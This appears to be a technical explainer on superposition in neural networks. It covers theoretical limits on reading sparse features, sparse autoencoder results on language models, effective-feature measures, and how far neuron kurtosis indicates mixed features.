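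Suppose a graph has a dot for each feature and a line between each pair that interferes. By Turán's theorem, a graph with no large group of unconnected dots must have many lines, so some probe must interfere with at least 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and activating those k features pushes the error above ε. The width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k), which nearly matches the upper limit.

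Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not change this rate. The high scores of the [1, −1] code with a ReLU are consistent with this, because they were averages over inputs, while Garg and colleagues require the probes to work on every input.

The proof also shows that readability depends on the overlaps between one feature's probe and *another* feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, and so do all the probes, but every feature remains readable. They add one large vector to all the directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. Measured overlaps between feature directions are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how later layers read those directions. Such arrangements are impossible, however, if the directions and probes all have length close to one.

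### Solving for the features

Compressed sensing needs far fewer dimensions because it uses a different decoder. From the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|fᵢ|, which favours lists with few non-zero entries. With suitable random directions and no noise, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to exactly recover every input with at most k active features.

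Shi and colleagues explain that a small overlap between pairs of directions is not enough to guarantee that features can be read back from h. A sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, under which the encoder roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Two different sparse inputs then produce different values of h, so a decoder can in principle tell them apart.

The k² and k results are compatible because the decoders do different amounts of work. Garg and colleagues apply the same map to every input, while compressed sensing solves a new optimisation problem for each one. There is also a route to a width proportional to k, up to logarithms, that keeps the probes fixed. Li and colleagues assume random directions and on-off features, choose the k active ones at random, and allow failure on rare inputs. A threshold on each linear reading then recovers all the features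 with high probability once the width exceeds

2k(√ln k + √ln(d − k))².

In the example layer, the amount of interference depends heavily on which features are active. For any inactive feature, activating the 100 features out of the other million whose directions overlap most with its own would produce a reading of about 6. With 100 features chosen at random, the typical error is 0.16. Interference grows in proportion to k in the worst case and √k in the typical case. Squaring these gives the k² and k in the required widths.

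| What the decoder must recover | Decoder | Width grows like | Estimate for k = 100, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of k features | One fixed linear map | k² log d | 2.2 million |
| Nearly all random combinations | Fixed linear map, then a threshold | k log d | 6,900 |
| Nearly all random combinations | Smallest sum of absolute values | k log(d/k) | 1,800 |

The first estimate is the width at which the coin-toss construction guarantees errors below ½. With 100 active features, this width exceeds a million dimensions, more than it would take to give every feature its own. With ten active features, it falls to about 22,000. The other two estimates are approximate at this size because they come from formulas for very large systems. The third also assumes that features are never negative.

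At a width of 4,096, an optimiser could therefore recover typical inputs but a layer of thresholds could not. A transformer layer cannot run an optimiser, so it is closer to the middle row. The same is true of the encoder in a ReLU sparse autoencoder, which may therefore miss features that a slower decoder would find.

### Storing features and computing new ones

Suppose one feature is "this text is French" and another is "this text mentions a dog". A later layer may need a feature that is active only when both are, which is the logical AND of the two.

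Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many such outputs a network can compute when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. They derived an upper limit by counting. Suppose a network design must be able to compute d′ chosen ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights must contain about d′ log d′ bits. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and there are only a few layers, d′ can be at most of order m²/log m.

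For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with one bit per weight, this gives a limit of roughly 900,000 outputs, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of bits per weight or matrices. Adler and Shavit also give a design that computes the ANDs exactly for inputs with two active features, using about √d′ log d′ neurons, which is close to the lower limit. Storage alone allows exponentially many features. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Adam Newgas infers from this gap between storage and computation that models face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

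Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how neurons can share the work of computing the AND of many feature pairs. For on-off features, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is an AND, so a simple network uses one neuron for each pair. In their network, each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the neurons connected to both.

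Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If only A and B are active, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If only A is active, all 20 output 0. If A is active with a third feature C that is connected to two of the 20, those two output 1 and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. Averaging keeps these errors small, and there are few of them because few features are active at once.

The number of neurons needed for *all* pairs grows only like (log d)⁸/ε² when each of the d input features has its own coordinate, and roughly like √d/ε² when the inputs are in superposition. These rates are of little use for networks of ordinary size. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, before any constant factors.

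For large d, this construction also uses less width than Adler and Shavit's limit would seem to require. The all-pairs task has about d²/2 outputs, for which the limit would give a width of order d. However, the limit applies to a design that can handle any list of ANDs, and one particular function may need much less width. The all-pairs task is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order.

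Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, the AND of every pair of features is linearly readable. A probe can therefore find a combination of two concepts even if the model never uses that combination. They suggest this may explain why researchers could train probes for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts in language models.

Small errors matter more once several layers compute in sequence, because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Hänni and colleagues solve this by alternating computing layers with layers that round the features back towards 0 or 1. GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, may do something similar, because small changes to an activation vector barely affect its output until they reach a certain size. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction.

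### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions show what weights could do, but not whether training finds them. A small network from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) has been central to that question. Dan Braun and colleagues trained the network, which has 50 neurons, to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes 50 of these perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. Their network had a lower error, which suggested that 50 neurons were computing 100 functions. Braun and colleagues were cautious about this interpretation because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

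Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network wrote its 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along random directions that were not quite perpendicular. A little of each input therefore leaked into the outputs for the others. To reduce the loss, the neurons had to produce

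ReLU(f) + Mf,

where the matrix M cancels the leak. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than the one that ignores half the inputs. A network trained with the leak lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. Increasing the leak from zero improved the loss, up to a point. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from correcting a linear error, although they could not fully explain the trained weights.

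A small change to the training brought sharing back. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection that caused the leak and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which weights large errors much more heavily. One error of 1 and ten errors of 0.3 give similar squared losses, 1 and 0.9, but their fourth-power losses are 1 and 0.08. Spreading the error over all the features therefore gives a much lower loss than ignoring half of them.

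Their network still ignored half the features when trained on squared error, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the second feature became the strongest output in every pair they tested, which is good evidence that the sets of neurons identify the features. The outputs were systematically too small because shrinking them also reduces interference.

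Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so their disagreement is better read as a correction and a second attempt than as a dispute between rival groups. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues had already shown sharing under squared error, so the task matters as well as the loss. Language models minimise a different loss from either of these, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, and none of these experiments tested it.

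### Where a language model may differ

The estimates for the example layer assume that all active features have value 1. A single feature with value 10 adds as much noise to a typical reading as 100 features with value 1, so a few strong features could produce most of the interference the layer can tolerate. The estimates also assume that features are sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are.

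The directions and the active features are also not random. Related features are often active together. They interfere less than the estimates assume if training has made their directions perpendicular, and more if it has placed them close together, though some of that interference is useful, as with "December" and "Christmas". Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some concepts span several dimensions or lie along curves, so these concepts may not have a single direction. Each such concept takes up more room than the formulas assign to one feature, and anything the list of features leaves out adds noise.

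Garg and colleagues note that the next layer does not read every feature, because it has only as many probes as neurons. If 16,384 neurons each read one feature from the example layer, with the threshold at ½, noise would cause about 11 false readings per input instead of 690.

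## How can superposition be measured in a trained language model?

The limits in the previous section assume a known list of features and directions, which nobody has for a trained language model. Many combinations of features and directions add up to the same activation vector h. Researchers therefore have to estimate the features before they can count them, and any error in the estimate carries over into the count.

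Researchers can name a property in advance, such as "this text is French", and train a probe to detect it. But probes only find properties that someone thought to look for. Shi and colleagues also point out that one can often read a value from h, as a successful probe does, without knowing which direction the network itself uses for it. Even when that direction is known, it takes an intervention to show that the network's behaviour depends on it.

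### How a sparse autoencoder estimates features

A sparse autoencoder estimates the features and their directions together, on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the following version.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record h at one layer for every token. Rescale the vectors so that their average squared length is m.
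2. Compute D numbers from each h, where D is much larger than m. Each is zᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ·h + bᵢ), with a learned vector aᵢ and bias bᵢ.
3. Rebuild the activation as ĥ = c + Σ zᵢŵᵢ, where c is a learned constant vector and ŵᵢ is a learned direction.
4. Adjust all the learned values to minimise the average of |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ|ŵᵢ|.

The directions ŵᵢ form a dictionary with D entries. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. Without the factor |ŵᵢ|, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making zᵢ small and ŵᵢ long. After training, each ŵᵢ estimates a feature direction, and zᵢ|ŵᵢ| estimates that feature's value.

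The penalty also acts as a threshold. Suppose h is a times a single direction of length one. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore sets small readings to zero, including many that come from interference, but it also makes the remaining readings too low.

A sparsity penalty can identify the true feature directions. If two features are perpendicular and only one is active, with value 1, a dictionary with the true directions uses one entry and has a penalty of λ. A dictionary with the 45-degree rotation from the first section needs two entries of 1/√2 each and has a penalty of 1.41λ, so minimizing the penalty favors the true directions.

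The same penalty can also favor a dictionary entry that matches neither feature. If both features are active with value 1, the penalty is 2λ with the true dictionary. A third entry pointing halfway between the two directions could represent both features by itself, with a penalty of 1.41λ. A ReLU encoder can keep that entry off unless both features are active, using the method that computed the AND in the previous section. An autoencoder with room for a third entry can therefore lower its penalty by using one, even though the layer holds only two features.

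### What large dictionaries found

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 dictionary entries were active on a token. They counted an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

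| Dictionary size | Dead entries | Live entries (approx.) | Average share active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | below 0.03% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | below 0.008% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | below 0.001% |

Some of the live entries were very specific. One became active at a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and at a division by zero, but not at spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

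Entries were less specific when they were weakly active. Interference could cause this, but so could an imperfect autoencoder or a slightly wrong label. Entries with similar directions tended to have related meanings, as in the small networks Prieto and colleagues studied.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally require a larger dictionary before they get an entry, so the rarest concepts are the most likely to be missing. Yet 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, a share they expected better training could reduce. The number of live entries therefore depends on both what Claude had learned and how well the autoencoder was trained.

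Researchers have since changed how autoencoders enforce sparsity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four newer designs on artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries, enough for one per feature. They looked for an entry close to each true direction.

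When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, recovered only three, though it still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three each recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

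The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which is therefore weak evidence that their entries match Claude's features. The artificial test was hard, though, and a real layer may be less crowded. The test had only 100 dimensions, and by the estimates in the previous section, reading back 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 840 dimensions with a layer of thresholds and 200 with an optimiser.

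### Turning a dictionary into a measure

Counting the live entries gives a very rare one as much weight as one that is active all the time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead weight each entry by its share of all the activity. If zᵢₛ is the activation of entry i on sample s, the share is

qᵢ = Σₛ zᵢₛ / Σⱼ Σₛ zⱼₛ.

From these shares they compute the Shannon entropy H, which measures how evenly the activity is spread, and take its exponential:

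H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, F = e^H, ψ = F/m.

F is the number of *effective features*. It equals n when n entries share all the activity equally, and 1 when one entry has all of it. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same activity without interference. Under this interpretation, ψ above 1 means superposition.

Take an invented layer with two neurons and a dictionary of four entries, whose activations over a sample add up to 40, 40, 10 and 10. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so

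H = −(0.8 × ln 0.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) = 0.733 + 0.461 = 1.194.

This gives F = 3.30 and ψ = 1.65. Other totals for the same four entries give quite different results.

| Totals of the four entries | Effective features F | ψ for two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The last row differs from the definition in the first section, which requires only that the features overlap and that a decoder can recover them. All four features might meet that definition, in which case the layer would hold two features per neuron even with ψ well below 1. Bereska and colleagues intend rare features to count for less, but rare features also share directions most easily.

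The measure can also be too high, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features with an unnecessary third entry for their combination. If the first feature alone, the second alone and both together are equally common, the totals are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1.41. F is then 2.96 and ψ is 1.48, although the two features do not overlap.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, each compressing 20 features into five neurons. They computed reference values from the networks' weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 entries on the activations alone. The measure's correlation with the reference values was 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure ranks networks correctly, but a correlation can be high even if every count is off by the same factor.

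They then applied it to several kinds of trained network:

- **Dropout.** This training method switches off neurons at random, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. One might expect ψ to rise, but the number of effective features fell by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that storing features redundantly leaves room for fewer of them.
- **Small algorithms.** Transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features. As Bereska and colleagues squeezed the reversal network from 45 dimensions into fewer, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and stopped there. Squeezing it further made the network fail. They think the features of these tasks are active too often to share dimensions.
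- **Modular addition.** A network first memorised sums and later, quite suddenly, learned the general rule. The number of effective features dropped sharply at that moment.
- **Image classifiers.** Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Training against such inputs should then reduce it. It did so for ten-class problems, by up to 60%, but for two-class problems the number of effective features as much as doubled.

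Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and is one of the smallest in the open Pythia family. The MLP blocks had the most effective features and the attention blocks the fewest. The number peaked in an early MLP block, at about 10,000 effective features according to one passage of the paper and 5,600 according to another. The output of that block has 512 dimensions, so ψ would be about 20 or 11. They advise using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as a literal count.

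### Testing for sparsity alone

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested the assumption that a language model's activations are sums of a few directions. They used sparse coding, which learns a dictionary but has no encoder. For each activation vector, the procedure picks the dictionary entry with the largest inner product, subtracts its contribution and repeats until no remaining entry would improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty for adding it.

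The obvious statistic is the number of non-zero coefficients, but tiny coefficients distort it. Deng and colleagues preferred what they call the normalized loss, with both parts averaged over inputs:

(|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ) / (λ max zᵢ).

With perfect reconstruction, this value is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. For example, coefficients of 1, 1 and ½ give 2.5, so a feature half as strong as the strongest counts as half a feature. Reconstruction errors raise the value.

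On artificial data with 1,024 feature directions in 256 dimensions, the normalized loss tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also distinguished sparse data from Gaussian data, vectors of widely varying length, and vectors whose coordinates were all +1 or −1. The plain count of non-zero coefficients failed to distinguish the vectors of varying length from sparse data. Heavy tails can therefore look like sparsity, which also matters when kurtosis is used as an indicator of superposition.

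Deng and colleagues then analysed the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts with, of BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the small TinyStories models. All were far sparser than a Gaussian. The vector for "season", for example, split into parts for television and radio shows, for the seasons of the year and for lengths of time. The number of active features grew with the embedding size, but more slowly. They also tested every layer in four versions of BERT and found that all the layers were sparse, with the first and last the sparsest.

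These results support the claim that features are sparse, which is one of the conditions that make sharing directions worthwhile. They do not establish that features share directions, because a layer with m perpendicular, rarely active features would pass the same test. The test also becomes weaker as superposition increases. Deng and colleagues note that even sparse data starts to look Gaussian when the features greatly outnumber the dimensions.

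### Neurons that respond to a word

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* examines a different source of error, the neuron mentioned earlier that detects the word "bank" in either sense. Its authors, Ait Hou and Hwa, took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two unrelated meanings from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They compared the neuron activations for pairs of sentences of four kinds:

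| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money), twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of the same word, such as "bank", activated more similar sets of neurons than synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. If shared neurons mainly reflected meaning, synonyms should have the higher similarity.

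Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference in similarity between the most similar pairs, which share both word and meaning, and the least similar, which are unrelated words. The ratio is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally and 1 if only the word contributes. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the model gradually separates the meanings. In LLaMA-2-70B it averaged 0.45.

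Sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem. Of the dictionary entries active for these ambiguous words, 18–32% in GPT-2 and 19–36% in Pythia-410M responded about equally to both meanings. Making the GPT-2 dictionary four times larger hardly changed its percentages. These results come from two small models, whereas the comparison of neurons covers nine models.

They are also less precise than they look. An entry counted as blind to meaning if its average activation for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. With about ten sentences per sense, chance alone can produce an error nearly that large in the difference. The paper's main example is an entry that is blind to meaning for 232 words and active on 47.5% of inputs, so it is very unlikely to be detecting one particular word.

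The confound undermines many claims that a neuron combines unrelated concepts. It affects feature counts less, because the word "bank" can be a feature even though it is not a concept. The proposed correction reclassifies only between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, a range that Ait Hou and Hwa describe as a conservative lower bound.

### Dictionaries that barely move from random

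If the entries of a dictionary match the model's features, a dictionary of nearly random directions should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using dictionaries with 32 times as many entries as the model's width. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions. The first had fixed random directions ŵᵢ, the second had fixed random encoder vectors aᵢ, and the third could learn its directions only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

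| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because the differences are so small, all four scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. If nearly random directions score almost as well, clear descriptions for most entries in a dictionary are much weaker evidence of this.

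The term "nearly random" could mislead, however. A direction allowed to turn by up to 37 degrees can reach an overlap of 0.6 with any perpendicular target, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02. The third restricted version could therefore learn a great deal, and its directions may point partly towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders train in much the same way, reducing their loss through small adjustments while most directions stay close to where they started.

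### One feature, many entries

Even an autoencoder that finds only real structure may not give a definite number of features. A larger dictionary can replace one entry with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

One test for feature splitting used a network with 64 neurons and three small, known tasks, with dictionaries from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With the sparsity penalty λ at 0.1 or 1, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01 it kept rising, and with λ at 10 most features disappeared. The plateau is some evidence against splitting, but the tasks limited how many meaningful features there could be. For a language model, nobody knows where the plateau should be or which λ is right.

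Some features may not have a single direction. Bereska and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues, which found that language models arrange some time-related concepts in circles. If a model represents the time of day as an angle on a circle, two numbers are enough to store it, but a dictionary has to cover the circle with separate directions, one for each stretch of the day. If the dictionary uses one entry at a time, 12 evenly spaced entries leave at most 6.7% of the squared length unexplained, and 50 leave at most 0.4%. Adding entries keeps improving the reconstruction, so the number of entries can keep growing even though the model stores only one angle.

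A circle doesn't prove that there is a single two-dimensional feature either. The 12 correlated features of Prieto and colleagues were separate but also formed a circle. The shape alone doesn't show whether the model uses the points as separate items or as values of one quantity.

### More features than dimensions, or only mixed neurons?

Findings about individual neurons are mostly evidence of mixing. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of their entries with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled entries, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This is a good reason to look beyond single neurons, but rotated perpendicular features or accidental mixing could produce the same result.

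Evidence for more features than dimensions has to come from counts, and the margins matter more than the exact numbers. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but published language models have at most a few tens of thousands of dimensions. If nine in ten live entries in the smallest dictionary were duplicates or artefacts, about 100,000 would remain, which is probably still more than the model's width. In Pythia-70M, even the lower figure would have to be inflated elevenfold by splitting for the true number to be as low as the model's 512 dimensions. In the sequence-reversing networks, by contrast, the same measure did not exceed 1.

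These margins make it likely but not certain that language models hold more features than dimensions. Nobody has shown that even a tenth of a large dictionary's entries are features the model uses. Interventions such as the one on the code-error entry are the best evidence for individual entries, but a few dozen successful interventions cannot show that a model uses thousands of features.

A more direct test would check whether a decoder can read more properties from a model's activations than the activations have dimensions. For Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, one could label 1,000 properties of text in advance, train a single decoder to read them all, and score each on new text. The properties would have to be roughly uncorrelated, or a few hundred underlying features could account for all of them. The decoder would also have to be nonlinear, because a linear one's average R² could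 not exceed 512/1,000, or about 0.51. Even then, the model might not use some of the properties the decoder can read, given Hänni and colleagues' result on random layers.

The output head avoids part of this difficulty because it has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and anyone with the weights can compute the overlaps between these directions.

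## What does the shape of a neuron's activations reveal?

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the settings. Running a model on text and recording one neuron's value at every token takes much less computation. The distribution of those values gives a clue to whether the neuron mixes many features, because a sum of many independent features tends towards a bell curve. Kurtosis indicates how close the distribution is to that curve. But this clue is easy to over-interpret, and two research groups have read non-Gaussian neurons in nearly opposite ways, one as neurons with a single clear role and the other as the most entangled neurons in the model.

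### How mixing lowers kurtosis

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write a neuron's activation, after subtracting its average, as a weighted sum of features:

y = Σ Wᵢuᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, d.

Here uᵢ is feature i, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and Wᵢ is its weight in this neuron. The equation fits best for the pre-activation, the neuron's value before the nonlinear function acts, because that value is still a linear function of the residual stream. Dravid and colleagues assume only that the features are uncorrelated. If the features are also independent, a short derivation gives the kurtosis of y.

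The variance of y is Σ Wᵢ². Expanding y⁴ gives products of four features, and any product in which some feature appears exactly once averages to zero. Only fourth powers and products of two squares remain, so

E[y⁴] = Σ Wᵢ⁴κᵢ + 3 Σ Wᵢ²Wⱼ²,

where κᵢ is the kurtosis of feature i and the second sum runs over i ≠ j. Three times the squared variance is 3 Σ Wᵢ⁴ + 3 Σ Wᵢ²Wⱼ². Subtracting it and dividing by the squared variance gives

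excess kurtosis of y = Σ Wᵢ⁴(κᵢ − 3) / (Σ Wᵢ²)².

If n independent features have equal weights and equal kurtosis, the excess kurtosis of their weighted sum is one feature's excess kurtosis divided by n. An on-off feature that is active with probability p has an excess kurtosis of [1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)], which is about 95 when the feature is active 1% of the time.

| Features mixed equally, each active 1% of the time | Excess kurtosis | Skewness, if all weights are positive |
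|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.31 |

Skewness falls more slowly than kurtosis, as 1/√n, but the contributions of positive and negative weights to it cancel. This doesn't happen with kurtosis because it depends on the weights' fourth powers, which are never negative.

When the weights are unequal, each feature contributes its excess kurtosis times the square of its share of the neuron's variance. A feature that is active 1% of the time and supplies half of the variance adds about 24 to the neuron's excess kurtosis. If it supplies a tenth and the rest is Gaussian, the total is 0.95, the same as for a hundred equal features. If it supplies 90% and ten other features, also active 1% of the time, supply 1% each, the total is about 77, of which the ten extra features account for only 0.1. Kurtosis is therefore a poor way to count the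 features in a neuron, because it mostly reflects whether one or a few rare features dominate.

For the same reason, a neuron's kurtosis does not show how far its features lie above the threshold of Scherlis and colleagues. An excess kurtosis of 1 could come from one feature with that value or from a hundred features with a value of 100 each.

### One shape, several causes

Low excess kurtosis is not a reliable sign of superposition, because a neuron's activations can be near-Gaussian even when no features overlap. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 100 features, with one feature per neuron, and each neuron has an excess kurtosis of 95. Rotating the feature directions with a matrix whose entries are all +0.1 or −0.1 makes every neuron mix all 100 features equally. Each neuron's excess kurtosis drops to 0.95, but the feature directions stay perpendicular. In the [1, −1] code, by contrast,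 two features share a single dimension, and its excess kurtosis is much higher, at 47.5.

A neuron can also have a kurtosis of 3 without mixing features. It may carry a single feature whose values follow a bell curve. Or it may carry a single on-off feature that is active about 21% of the time, a rate at which excess kurtosis is zero. The on-off neuron takes only two values, so its distribution is not bell-shaped.

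The formula fails when features are dependent, and the actual excess kurtosis can be higher or lower than it predicts. If 100 features are all active on the same 1% of tokens, a neuron that adds them up behaves like one on-off feature, with an excess kurtosis of 95 instead of the 0.95 it would have if they were independent. If each token activates exactly one of the 100 features, and half of them have a weight of +1 and half −1, the neuron's activation is always +1 or −1, and its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value.

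Uncorrelated features can still be dependent, for instance if they all vary more in some kinds of text than in others. Suppose a neuron's values are Gaussian both in computer code and in other text, but their standard deviation is three times as large in code, which makes up a tenth of the tokens. The overall kurtosis is then about 8.3, although the neuron is equally mixed in both kinds of text. Deng and colleagues encountered the same problem when vectors of varying length were mistaken for sparse ones.

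The shape also depends on whether activations are measured before or after the nonlinearity. If a neuron's pre-activations are Gaussian with a mean two standard deviations below zero, a ReLU sets about 98% of them to zero, and the output has a kurtosis of about 190. Heavy tails after the nonlinearity may therefore mean only that the neuron is rarely active. The main neuron studies below all use pre-activations.

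### Four statistics with the same name

Papers on language models use "kurtosis" for at least four different quantities. Each describes the spread of a different set of numbers.

| Kurtosis over | For one | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Neuron | The neuron occasionally takes extreme values |
| Coordinates | Token | A few coordinates dominate the activation vector |
| Entries | Weight matrix | A few weights are much larger than the rest |
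| The vocabulary | Neuron's output vector | The neuron strongly affects the scores of only a few tokens |

Within one model, the kurtosis of a coordinate over tokens can differ greatly from the kurtosis over the coordinates of a single token. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, one of which is always 50 while the others are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each varying coordinate has a kurtosis of 3 over tokens, but the kurtosis over a single token's coordinates is about 590 because of the constant coordinate. Real models have coordinates of roughly this kind, so a kurtosis in the hundreds for one token's vector is not evidence of how sparse its features are.

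The mixing formula applies only to kurtosis over tokens. Dravid and colleagues measure how selective neurons are using kurtosis over the vocabulary, which depends only on the weights.

### Extreme values and sampling error

For N independent values from a Gaussian, the standard error of the sample kurtosis is about √(24/N). With ten thousand values the error is about 0.05, so an excess kurtosis of 0.95 would be clearly detectable and one of 0.095 barely detectable. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so reaching the same precision takes more tokens.

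Kurtosis is much harder to estimate for heavy-tailed data. A single value 50 standard deviations from the mean, among a million Gaussian values, raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 9. Such a value may have nothing to do with the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) counted 105 neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the token marking the beginning of a sequence. Including or excluding that position could change their kurtosis a great deal.

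A sample can also miss the rare activations that most affect kurtosis. A feature active on one token in a million has an excess kurtosis of about a million, but about 90% of samples of 100,000 tokens don't contain it. A neuron with this feature would look Gaussian in most samples and extremely heavy-tailed in the rest.

One alternative is to fit Student's t distribution to the tails. Its parameter ν controls how quickly the tails fall off, and its excess kurtosis is 6/(ν − 4), or 6 when ν = 5. If ν is 4 or less, the kurtosis is infinite. The kurtosis of a sample is still finite, but it tends to grow with sample size, so comparing two models measured on different amounts of text would be meaningless. The estimate of ν stays finite, though it depends on how well the distribution fits.

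Another alternative is to measure the distance of the whole distribution from a Gaussian. For the Wasserstein distance, one rescales the values to mean 0 and variance 1, sorts them, pairs each with the value at the same rank in a Gaussian and averages the gaps:

WD = ∫ |F⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q)| dq, for q from 0 to 1.

F⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the neuron's values lie, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the corresponding value for a Gaussian. A single extreme value has little effect because it contributes only one gap among many. The next table compares the two statistics for some simple distributions.

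| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| A million Gaussian values, one of them replaced by 50 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.15 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.15 |
| On-off, active 50% of the time | −2 | 0.54 |
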